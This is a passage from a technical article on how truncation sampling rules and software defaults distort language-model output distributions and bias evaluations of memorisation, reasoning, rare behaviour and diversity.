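Kempton and Burrell measured this with Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. For each setting, they generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts, all beginning with "The", and calculated how much truncation changed the ratio within each pair. They chose top-k and top-p settings that kept similar probability mass on average, so that the comparison would be fair. The table converts their results from logarithms to factors and shows matched settings side by side.

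| Setting | Median change in the ratio | Change exceeded by 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | 18,000 times | 77 billion times |
| Top-p, p = 0.65 | 98 times | 82,000 times |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 26 times | 2,800 times |
| Top-p, p = 0.88 | 2.6 times | 15 times |
| Top-k, k = 150 | 6.6 times | 125 times |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |

With top-k at 50, if the model assigns two of these texts equal probability, the sampler will typically produce one of them 26 times as often as the other. Top-p distorts much less because its kept mass can't fall below p, so texts of the same length have more similar weights. With top-k, the kept mass can be almost 1 after one context and much lower after another. A fixed cutoff doesn't guarantee a useful minimum kept mass either, but Kempton and Burrell didn't test one. They found the same pattern in four other models from the Llama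 and Pythia families.

### The dispute over whole-output rescaling

Whole-output rescaling, which discards any output containing a masked token and starts again from the prompt, would preserve these ratios. Kempton and Burrell argue that it would also produce a better set of texts, measuring diversity by entropy and quality by the average of log p, the log-probability of the text under the original model. Whole-output rescaling has the highest possible sum of the two, log(1 − L), among all distributions over the reachable texts. Under step-by-step rescaling, −log q + log p equals log W for every text, so the sum is the average of log W, which is at most log(1 − L), the logarithm of the average weight. The shortfall is zero if all texts have the same weight, and it tends to grow as the weights become more uneven.

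Their experiment with 15-token texts agreed. At any given entropy, whole-output rescaling tended to produce text with a higher log-probability.

Gareev and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They sampled from four Pythia models, stopping each text at its natural end or at 512 tokens. Because restarting from the prompt is slow, they approximated whole-output rescaling with independent Metropolis–Hastings, which goes through 500 ordinary truncated samples in turn, keeping one text at a time. The next text replaces the current one with probability W(next)/W(current), or with certainty if this ratio is above one. The text kept at the end is approximately a sample from the whole-output distribution.

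On MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human writing, Pythia-2.8B with top-k at 50 scored 0.288 with step-by-step rescaling and 0.038 with whole-output rescaling. With top-p at 0.9, the scores were 0.507 and 0.110. The texts from whole-output rescaling were shorter and more repetitive, and often contained stray symbols or fragments of code.

Gareev and colleagues suggest that the distortion from step-by-step rescaling is useful because it raises the probability of varied texts much more than that of repetitive ones. When a model gets stuck repeating itself, it gives each next token a probability near 1, so the kept mass is also close to 1 and step-by-step rescaling barely raises the text's probability. Whole-output rescaling raises the probability of both kinds of text by the same factor.

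Kempton and Burrell reply that the results are compatible. They point out that Gareev and colleagues compared the two methods at the same k or p, where whole-output rescaling produces less diverse text, and that MAUVE penalises a lack of diversity as well as bad writing. They think length matters more. In Gareev and colleagues' experiment, whole-output rescaling produced texts that were almost four times shorter at some settings, whereas Kempton and Burrell fixed the length in advance.

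Fixing the length helps isolate truncation's effect on wording, but it removes the effect on length, which is one of the main effects when the model can end its own output. Most evaluations let the model finish its answer, so the experiment by Gareev and colleagues is closer to what a researcher would encounter. Neither kind of truncation helped their models much. In two samples from Pythia-2.8B, plain sampling scored 0.587 and 0.534 on MAUVE, and the best truncated setting scored 0.561.

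## Evaluation studies whose results depend on the cutoff

Truncation often leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, but the sampling rule can determine the result when an evaluation depends on one exact passage, one way of solving a problem or a few rare replies. Most of these studies use top-k or top-p, which cause the same kinds of error as a fixed cutoff.

### Memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. The usual test gives a model the start of a training passage, lets it continue by always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding), and checks whether the continuation matches the original exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with a probability. If a single sample reproduces the rest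 of passage z with probability p_z, the chance of at least one copy in n samples is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. In one example, Pythia 12B reproduces a passage with probability 16.2%, so 14 samples give a 90% chance of a copy. Computing p_z requires no sampling, because teacher forcing gives the probability of each token, and the software then applies the truncation rule and multiplies the results.

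The main experiments used top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature one on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection in the models' training data. Each passage had a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation to extract. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages. Repeated sampling extracted at most 9.04%, no matter how many samples the formula allowed, and Hayes and colleagues describe this as the worst-case rate for that model and sampler.

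The sampler causes the ceiling, because a passage with any token outside the top 40 has p_z = 0 and no value of n makes it extractable. An appendix to the paper shows that roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 passages had p_z = 0. With plain sampling at temperature one, every passage had a positive probability, so the worst-case rate would eventually reach 100% as n grows.

A sampler that can write any text will eventually write every email, even those the model hasn't memorised. As a control, Hayes and colleagues repeated the measurement on emails the model had never seen. With 500,000 samples each, 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Researchers therefore need a minimum value of p_z to separate memorisation from luck. The 9.04% ceiling is a poor substitute because it depends only on whether each token ranks in the top 40.

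Hayes and colleagues also found that, with many samples, a larger k gave a higher extraction rate. With a single sample and p = 0.1, however, k = 2 extracted about 1.5% of passages, more than k = 40 or k = 80. They explain that a smaller k can raise a passage's probability by removing competing tokens, or reduce it to zero by removing one of the passage's own tokens. On Wikipedia and GitHub passages, top-k sampling with k = 40 and plain sampling gave fairly similar curves, so the choice between them probably makes little difference to overall rates at ordinary numbers of samples.

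The cutoff can make a large difference to the estimate for one passage. The 41st most probable token can have a probability of up to 1/41, or about 2.4%. If a 50-token passage contains such a token and the model is almost certain of the other 49, the model could reproduce the passage about once in 41 tries, but the top-40 measure would give it a probability of zero. This case requires an unusually flat distribution, but the measure would also give zero for an otherwise memorised letter containing a surname with a probability of 0.5%, if 40 other names were more likely. Rescaling instead raises the estimate, as in the earlier example of the 200-token passage.

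In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, used the first half of each window as the prompt, and calculated the probability of the second half with top-k at 40 and temperature 1. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Averages hide such cases, since the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books from which the 200 came.

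The 0.1% threshold makes these results less sensitive to truncation than the worst-case rate is. A 50-token passage passes only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%, so the model is nearly certain at most steps and top-k removes little. Rescaling also seems unlikely to produce false positives. In a novel published after the Llama models were trained, no passage except a copyright notice and popular quotations had even a trillionth of the threshold probability, and these probabilities already included any increase from rescaling.

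Missed passages are a more likely error. A word falls in the second half of about 20 overlapping windows. If it is outside the top 40 in all of them, they all get a probability of zero and the word counts as not memorised. Nearby text can still count, through windows that end before the word or start after it. The result for *1984* would therefore probably hold under a different sampling rule, but the figure for a partly memorised book with a few surprising words may be too low.

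The cutoff matters for the legal question of whether a model itself contains a copy of a book. Cooper and colleagues write that a passage with p_z = 0 will never appear, no matter how many times someone enters the prompt. That is true with top-40 sampling, but anyone who downloads an open model can sample without the cutoff.

Counting near-copies recovers some of the extraction risk that truncation removes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all continuations within a small number of token edits of the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing an exact copy under top-k at 40, and at least a 35.8% chance of producing a close one. For some other passages, the risk rose from zero to more than 85% when near-copies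 were counted. An exact copy has zero probability under this cutoff if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40, so allowing a single token to differ can raise the risk from zero to a high value.

There are far too many near-copies to check one by one, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 samples per passage to estimate a probability of 0.1% reliably. Cooper and colleagues instead use a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with each of its 40 permitted tokens, and keeps the best 20 again. They then add up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples and gives a lower bound for the top-40 sampler. The bound doesn't hold for the model itself, because rescaling has raised each continuation's probability. The search already calculates the kept mass at every step, so not dividing by it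 would give a bound that holds for the model too.

Other features of a sampler change measured memorisation. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extend the measure to models that fill in blanks throughout a text over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. They prove that filling the blanks in smaller groups, in the same order, never lowers the probability of an exact copy, provided that more correct context never makes the right tokens less likely. Their experimental results are consistent with this.

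### Reasoning ability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. Researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. Wu and colleagues study this by sampling thousands of answers per question from a trained model and the model it started as, and recording which questions each solves at least once.

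The study defines s(x) as the probability that one sampled answer to question x is correct, and calls a question accessible at resolution ε if s(x) is greater than ε. This ε is a threshold on the combined probability of all correct answers to a question, whereas the ε in ε-sampling is a threshold on the probability of a single token. Since s(x) is calculated under the study's own sampling settings, including any truncation, a token cutoff can make s(x) zero before the accessibility threshold is applied.

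For most comparisons, Wu and colleagues drew between 1,024 and 8,192 answers per question, and up to 16,384 on a set of puzzles called Reasoning Gym. They compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with long reinforcement-learning training, with its base model on 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions and neither solved 793. Of the remaining 223, the base model alone solved 175 and the trained model alone solved 48. Chance differences between two identical models would split roughly evenly, so random variation doesn't explain this imbalance.

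An appendix gives the sampling settings as temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. This combination truncates much more than top-p at 0.95 does at temperature one. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to 0.965 and 0.035. The first token now exceeds 0.95 by itself, so top-p masks the second. In a choice between two tokens, the less likely one can never appear if its probability at temperature one is below about 14.6%. (This assumes that the software applies the temperature first. In the other order, the limit is 5%.)

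If every correct answer to a question requires a token with 12% probability, sampling with these settings will therefore never produce one, even in 16,384 samples. The settings can also exaggerate the effects of training. If training lowers a necessary token's probability from 20% to 10%, thousands of samples without masking would still include it many times, but these settings would remove it and the question would count as lost. An increase from 10% to 20% would likewise count as a gain. If training mostly concentrates probability on the model's preferred options, the settings will inflate the losses more than the gains.

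A fixed cutoff applied to both models has the same effect on less likely tokens. Suppose a question can be solved only by using a token whose probability is 0.002 in the base model and 0.0002 in the trained model, and every answer that uses it is correct. In 8,192 samples without a cutoff, the base model is almost certain to solve the question at least once, and the trained model has an 81% chance. A cutoff of 0.0009 masks the token only in the trained model, so the trained model's chance falls to zero while the base model's barely changes.

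It is harder to tell how much this affected the actual counts. Wu and colleagues report token entropy, which measures uncertainty about each next token, and answer entropy, which measures how varied the final answers are. They average each over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. The table shows both entropies before and after training, in natural-logarithm units, along with the numbers of questions gained and lost. The ProRL counts are for its first version.

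| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 36 | 163 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 1.30 to 0.66 |
| AceReason-7B | 28 | 56 | 0.37 to 0.23 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | 0.37 to 0.16 | 0.75 to 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 8 | 23 | 0.33 to 0.14 | 0.54 to 0.38 |

Token entropy fell in the three larger models, so their less likely tokens probably dropped below the cutoff more often after training. But ProRL lost the most questions even though its token entropy rose, so differences in average entropy can't fully explain the losses. The average also covers thousands of tokens per answer, and only a few of them may decide whether the answer is correct.

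Some of the Reasoning Gym results look like an effect of truncated sampling. On one task, ProRL solved 90.1% of the problems whether it had eight attempts at each or 1,024, while the base model reached 100% with 32. ProRL's success rate would level off like this if the sampler masked a token that the remaining problems required, or if training had made their correct answers extremely improbable. Every model in the study used the same temperature and top-p, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

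Two other results suggest that training did change the models in the direction the counts indicate. Wu and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to reasoning written by two other systems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In every reported comparison, training had made this reasoning less probable on questions that only the base model solved and more probable on questions that only the trained model solved. This test doesn't sample from the models under study, so top-p can't have caused the pattern. But it concerns a few particular texts, and a solution can become less probable without becoming practically impossible.

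The other result compares two ways of training the same base model on the same problems, with 256 samples per question. The number of solved questions stayed level or rose on all six benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, but fell on four of them after reinforcement learning. The sampling settings therefore don't produce a loss after every kind of training. They may still have widened the gap between the two methods, if reinforcement learning left less probability on the minority options that these settings remove.

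The 48 gains and 175 losses are a sound description of the two models at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which is close to how people often run such models. Both numbers are probably too high as estimates of what the models can do at temperature one.

### Rare and harmful behaviour

A reply that a model gives once in 100,000 tries will seldom appear in testing, but a widely used service will produce it often. Among methods for estimating such probabilities, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes those that look for rare outputs across many random inputs from those that keep the input fixed and estimate how often repeated sampling gives a harmful reply. A cutoff on output tokens mainly affects the second group.

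The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a nonprofit that works on theoretical problems in AI safety, studied the first kind of problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*. Its models always output the most probable token, so all the randomness is in the input. For a distribution D of input texts and a target token t, the quantity to estimate is the probability that a model M outputs t:

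P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

Top-k, top-p, min-p and a fixed cutoff with the usual fallback all keep the most probable token, so none of them would change this quantity.

ARC tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. The target outputs had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce one. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the target more often, then reweights the results. The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. One version splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines n samples of each into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests. ARC argues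 that extrapolation could still be useful when inputs that produce the target are too hard to find, such as when a model computes a cryptographic hash.

The experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent. ARC suggests that future work could generate the inputs with another language model. Truncation would then matter again, because a model that samples with a cutoff can't produce some unusual inputs, and those may be the ones that trigger the rare output.

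When the input is fixed and the outputs are random, truncation changes the quantity being estimated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular query. The researchers found that repeated sampling at temperature 1.0 significantly increased the number of queries that got at least one harmful reply, even from instruction-tuned models and without prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. They conclude that the probability of harm is often low but not zero. A cutoff could hide this result, as it did in the earlier example of the dangerous request.

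Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate from a small test to as many as a thousand times more queries. Truncation could bias the forecast in either direction. If a query can produce the behaviour only through a masked token, its probability falls to zero, but rescaling the remaining tokens' probabilities can raise the estimates for other queries.

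Researchers usually check methods like these against a very large number of direct samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that follows many partial texts, copies those approaching the behaviour, and adjusts their weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In a test on toxic stories, each method had a budget of 14,336 samples, and the reference value came from 1,048,576 direct samples. Only 13 of those were toxic, which gives a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so even a million samples give a fairly rough reference.

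If a rare-event method and direct sampling use the same sampling rule, agreement between their estimates can't show whether truncation has changed the result. Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴ and a cutoff reduces this to 10⁻⁶. A good rare-event method and 100 million direct samples will both give about 10⁻⁶, which underestimates the model's original probability by a factor of 100. Rare-event methods need fewer samples, but they still estimate the probability under whichever distribution the researcher specifies.

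*PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding realistic examples of rare behaviour, makes this dependence easy to see. If S is the set of texts that show a behaviour, the goal is to sample each text y in S with probability

p(y) / p(S)

where p is the model's distribution and p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour. If truncation makes every text in S unreachable, p(S) is zero and there is nothing to sample. Otherwise, the method returns only the examples that survive the cutoff.

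One of the behaviours in PosteriorBench is switching to another language, which a cutoff could easily remove. Suppose that at each step of a 500-token English reply, 10,000 foreign-language tokens have a combined probability of 0.00002. Without a cutoff, about 1% of replies would contain at least one of these tokens. Each token's probability is far below any common cutoff, so a cutoff of 0.0003 would reduce that rate to zero.

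Truncation can also make a rare behaviour common. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies excessively long replies in ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and endless repetition in the open models. Its method, RareTrap, estimates the probability of very rare cases using a series of increasingly severe thresholds. If 10% of replies pass the first threshold, 10% of those pass the second and 10% of those pass the third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1%.

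A reply ends before the length limit only if the sampler draws the end token, and a cutoff can mask that token. Suppose a model is producing a long list and gives the end token a probability of 0.0005 at every step. Without truncation, the list has a 0.7% chance of continuing for 10,000 tokens. With a cutoff of 0.0009, the sampler can never draw the end token. A researcher who used this cutoff would find that the list always reaches the length limit, even if this is rare under the model's own distribution.

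The researchers sampled the two commercial models with the provider's default settings, so their estimates describe the deployed services and not necessarily the models' own distributions. The comparison with direct sampling can't reveal a difference, because the researchers ran it on identical configurations.

### Diversity and uncertainty

Researchers also use repeated samples to judge how sure a model is of an answer. If ten samples give ten different answers, the model is probably guessing. Semantic entropy measures this variation by grouping sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and calculating the entropy of the groups. A high value means the model may have made up its answer.

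Grouping samples by meaning removes the effect of truncation on wording, but not its effect on which facts the samples state. Suppose someone asks for the birthplace of an obscure poet, and a model names one town with probability 0.40 and 750 other towns with probability 0.0008 each. Ten samples drawn without a cutoff will typically contain the first town four times and six different others, which gives a semantic entropy of about 2.5 bits. A cutoff of 0.001 masks the 750 other towns. All ten samples then name the same town and the semantic entropy is zero, so a guess with probability 0.40 looks like knowledge.

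In this case truncation produces overconfidence when the model is guessing, which is what the measure should detect. A question with two plausible answers at 0.60 and 0.40 would be almost unaffected. Someone who tested the method only on questions with a few possible answers might conclude that the cutoff makes no difference, and then apply the method to names, dates and places, which have many more possible answers.

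Wu and colleagues report answer entropies, which are a simpler version of this measurement. They group answers that match exactly after processing, and treat incomplete outputs as one more answer. Answer entropy fell after reinforcement learning in every comparison. For ProRL, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66, which is equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. The samples came from the same truncated sampler at temperature 0.6, so both values are probably lower than they would be with plain sampling at temperature one. The reported fall could be too large or too small, depending on how much entropy each model lost because of these sampler settings.

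These results also show that token entropy is a poor guide to the diversity of answers. After training, ProRL had higher token entropy but gave more consistent final answers. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B, which started from the same model, but its answers were slightly more varied. A sampling rule that barely changes token entropy can therefore still noticeably change the answers, and the reverse is also possible.

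Studies of homogeneity measure how similar outputs are, either across samples from one model or between different models. Truncation can make different models look more similar than their own distributions are. Suppose two models both behave as in the earlier example of the teachers' names, with the same 30 common names but no overlap between their sets of 500 less common ones. The total variation distance between the models is 0.40. With a cutoff of 0.001, both models sample evenly from the same 30 names and the distance is zero. A researcher might attribute this similarity to shared training data when the sampler had removed the names on which the models differed.

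### Tests with an acceptance threshold

Some studies calculate the probability of a given continuation instead of sampling, and count the continuation as accepted if its probability passes a threshold. The ε-truncated support of a network, described earlier, is a test of this kind with a threshold for each token. The book study by Cooper and colleagues applies its threshold to a whole 50-token continuation, after top-k has removed some continuations.

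A text can pass a threshold on individual token probabilities and fail one on total probability, or the reverse. If 49 of the 50 tokens are almost certain and one has a probability of 1%, the continuation fails a token threshold of 2%, but its total probability is about 1%, ten times the minimum in the book study. A threshold on total probability also becomes stricter as the text gets longer. Cooper and colleagues note that 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a total probability of about 0.5%, while 100 such tokens have only 0.0027%. Only the shorter text would count as memorised at their 0.1% threshold.

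Cooper and colleagues also varied the threshold. The table shows the percentage of each book's text, measured in characters, that falls inside at least one continuation whose probability reaches each threshold. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of books in training.

| Model | Book | 1% threshold | 10% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
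| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The two books differ greatly for both Llama models at every threshold. The amount of *Harry Potter* that counts as memorised is much less stable. Between the 1% and 50% thresholds, it halves for Llama 3.1 70B and falls by more than 80% for Llama 1 65B. For Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* has slightly more memorised text than the other book at the 1% threshold, but less at the other two thresholds. Small differences between books or models therefore need to be checked at several thresholds before they can support a conclusion.

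The table varies only the threshold on the whole continuation and keeps k at 40. A passage with any token outside the top 40 has a measured probability of zero, so lowering the threshold can't include it. Testing whether such passages affect the result would require varying k too, as Hayes and colleagues did for the Enron emails. This would take little compute, because one pass over a passage gives the token probabilities for every value of k.

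## Cutoffs that software applies without being asked

A paper that reports sampling at temperature one gives only one of several settings. The program that generated the text also used values for top-k and top-p, which were defaults if the researchers didn't set them. Many open models come with a file, generation_config.json, that contains the developer's recommended sampling settings. If the file omits a setting, the program uses its own default. A researcher who changes only the temperature keeps all the other defaults, including any truncation.

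### One model, different samplers

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) lists the default settings of several programs. The table covers three of them: Hugging Face's Transformers library; vLLM, an engine for running models at high speed; and Ollama, which runs models through another engine, llama.cpp. T is temperature, k is top-k and p is top-p.

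| Model | Transformers 4.57 | vLLM 0.8.5 | Ollama 0.31.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | T = 1.0, k = 64, p = 0.95 | T = 1.0, no truncation | T = 1.0, k = 64, p = 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | T = 0.6, k = 50, p = 0.90 | T = 1.0, no truncation | T = 0.8, k = 40, p = 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | T = 0.7, k = 20, p = 0.80 | T = 1.0, no truncation | T = 0.8, k = 40, p = 0.90 |

Gemma is the easiest of the three models to misreport, because all three programs sample it at temperature one by default but two of them also truncate the distribution. A researcher who sets Qwen's temperature to one in Transformers is still sampling with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.80.

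Two default cutoffs can remove more together than either does alone. In the earlier example, 30 common teachers' names have a probability of 0.02 each and 500 others have 0.0008 each. Alone, Gemma's top-p of 0.95 would keep 468 of these names, and its top-k of 64 would keep 64. But if the software applies top-k first and rescales before applying top-p, the 30 common names hold 95.7% of the remaining probability, so top-p removes the other 34. The sampler can then produce only 30 names, though researchers could still accurately report using temperature one.

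Software is less likely to apply a fixed cutoff that the researcher didn't choose. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the default for ε as 0.0, which turns it off, and vLLM has no built-in ε setting. But a researcher who chooses a fixed cutoff may also get a top-k cutoff without choosing it, because Transformers uses a top-k of 50 when the model's file doesn't set one. On human-written text, a fixed cutoff of 0.0003 alone keeps 91 tokens on average, so the unreported top-k would often be the stricter rule.

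### Defaults that depend on the version and the way in

Masoudian and colleagues write that vLLM ignores the model's file. They read vLLM's settings from SamplingParams, the object a Python program uses to specify how to sample. By default, temperature and top-p are 1 and top-k and min-p are off, so a program that creates this object and sets only the temperature does sample without truncation.

According to vLLM's *Generative Models* page, the engine applies the model's generation_config.json by default when a program doesn't supply SamplingParams. vLLM's server also loads the file by default, so a request that sets only the temperature keeps any top-k and top-p values in the file. Two researchers could run the same model in vLLM at temperature one and sample from different distributions because one supplies SamplingParams in Python and the other uses the server. Setting the generation-config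 option to "vllm" makes vLLM ignore the file.

The default has also changed over time. According to the *Basic With Model Default Sampling* example in vLLM's documentation for version 0.7.2, the engine loaded the model's file only if the user asked for it. A script that relied on the defaults could start truncating after an upgrade, even if its code hadn't changed. SGLang, another engine, probably reads the file too. In *Update generation_config.json*, the user chriswritescode proposed editing one model's file so that SGLang would follow its sampling settings and stop producing looping text.

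By default, llama.cpp applies three truncation rules at once. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* lists them as a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, with a temperature of 0.8. The study tested one rule at a time by specifying the samplers to use in every request, which switched off the defaults for the rest.

By default, llama.cpp truncates before it applies the temperature. The order makes no difference for top-k, because temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking, but it matters for rules that depend on the probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the cutoff is 0.0009, and the temperature is 0.7. If the cutoff comes first, the second token stays available, and the sampler draws it about once in 19,000 tries. If the temperature comes first, the token's probability falls to 0.00005 and the cutoff masks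 it.

At temperature one, applying temperature before or after truncation gives the same distribution, because dividing the logits by one changes nothing. *Temperature Fragility* reports that reversing this order for top-p and min-p changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Any change at 1.0 must have been sampling noise. The order of two truncation rules can still matter at temperature one. If the software had applied Gemma's top-p before its top-k, 64 names would have survived instead of 30.

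Even with every truncation rule off, a sampler may not reproduce the far tail exactly. vLLM draws tokens using 32-bit random numbers by default, and according to its documentation, these can cut off some very unlikely tokens. A slower 64-bit option preserves them. If the random numbers have the usual 24 bits of precision, the problem affects tokens whose probability is roughly one in ten million or less, far below any commonly used cutoff.

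### Inherited settings as a confound

In their main benchmark, Garcés Arias and colleagues compare 59 decoding settings on each of six open models to find out what makes generated text detectable. They acknowledge that the nominal settings don't isolate a single rule, because the software's defaults added truncation.

The runs that varied only the temperature are the easiest to misread. With the Transformers fallback, the run at temperature 1.0 would be a top-k sample with k = 50, but a reader would naturally take it as a sample from the model's own distribution. Similarly, a run labelled "top-p 0.95" would also apply top-k.

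The defaults also make it harder to compare models. Text from Llama-3.1 was the easiest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.993, and text from Falcon 2 was the hardest, at 0.945. Part of this gap may come from the default settings in the models' files, if those settings differ. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a default temperature of 0.6, so a top-k run that didn't set the temperature would have sampled from a sharpened distribution. Garcés Arias and colleagues note this confound, and in their smaller follow-up experiment they applied each rule in isolation.

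Readers of most papers can't check for such problems. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 that ran open models locally. Of these, 2,257 provided no code, and only 820 of those named the engine. Another 6,098 linked to a GitHub repository, but 3,860 of the repositories specified the software they needed, and those lists don't always give an exact version. A reader who doesn't know the engine, its version and the model's file can't tell from "temperature one" which distribution a study sampled from.

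### How much the defaults change benchmark scores

Masoudian and colleagues also measured how much the choice of software affects results. They ran the three models in the table on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias, using five frameworks: two interfaces to Transformers, the LangChain wrapper, vLLM and Ollama. They calculated the variance of the score across frameworks for each model and benchmark, then averaged these variances.

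| Generation settings | Average variance across frameworks |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.00074 |
| Sampling with matched settings | 0.00112 |
| Each framework's own sampling settings, 256-token limit | 0.00118 |
| All of each framework's defaults | 0.00190 |

They attribute about 39% of the variance under default settings to the frameworks themselves, and the rest to sampling noise and differing defaults. Letting each framework use its own temperature and truncation raised the variance only from 0.00112 to 0.00118. Most of the increase from differing defaults appeared when the length limits also differed. vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit.

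The Gemma results come closest to isolating the effect of truncation. With the 256-token limit, Gemma ran at temperature one in every framework, and only vLLM did not truncate, according to the recorded settings. Scores on the factual benchmarks differed from those of the reference framework by 0.42 points on average, compared with 0.54 under matched settings. Even if vLLM caused the whole difference, its own average gap would be only 1.7 points, which agrees with the accuracy experiments described earlier. For Llama, the average difference on factual benchmarks rose from 2.1 to 9.5 points, but its default temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, so the effect of truncation can't be separated from that of temperature.

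The recorded settings may also be incomplete. The two Transformers interfaces have identical recorded settings, but with the 256-token limit their results differed significantly in 17 of 33 comparisons. With matched settings, they differed in only two.

Comparing a truncated run in one framework with an untruncated run in another is a poor test of truncation, because frameworks can differ even under greedy decoding, which truncation doesn't affect. Pape and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with greedy decoding in five engines and the Transformers library, and found that its GSM8K accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Much of the gap came from Ollama's default repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Turning the penalty off raised accuracy in Ollama by 11.7 points.

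### What closed interfaces reveal

Closed models run on their developers' servers, so researchers can't inspect the configuration. As of July 2026, the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces checked in *Temperature Fragility* both had a default temperature of 1.0. That default doesn't show whether the service also cuts off low-probability tokens, and Pape and colleagues warn that hidden components of such services can change without notice.

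Some interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. By default, vLLM returns at most 20 per step, a limit it takes from OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, plus the chosen token's if it isn't among them. In the teachers' names example, the 20 listed names would have a total probability of 0.40. The remaining 0.60 would be spread over the other ten common names and all 500 uncommon ones, and the list wouldn't show how much of it lay below a cutoff.

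The reported probabilities also depend on whether the software calculates them before or after truncation. By default, vLLM reports them before truncation, so the list can include tokens that the sampler will never draw. It can instead report them after truncation, when masked tokens have a probability of zero. A separate option returns the set of tokens kept for each sample.

### Inferring a hidden rule from outputs

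Even if an interface returns only text, an outsider can look for truncation by sampling the first token of a reply many times and counting the distinct tokens. How this count varies across prompts depends on the truncation rule. Suppose a model has the earlier distributions over pets and teachers' names, and also picks each number from 1 to 100 with equal probability. The table shows how many distinct tokens each sampler can produce.

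| Rule | Pets | Teachers' names | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 530 | 100 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 5 | 405 | 90 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 4 | 30 | 100 |
| ε = 0.001 | 8 | 30 | 100 |

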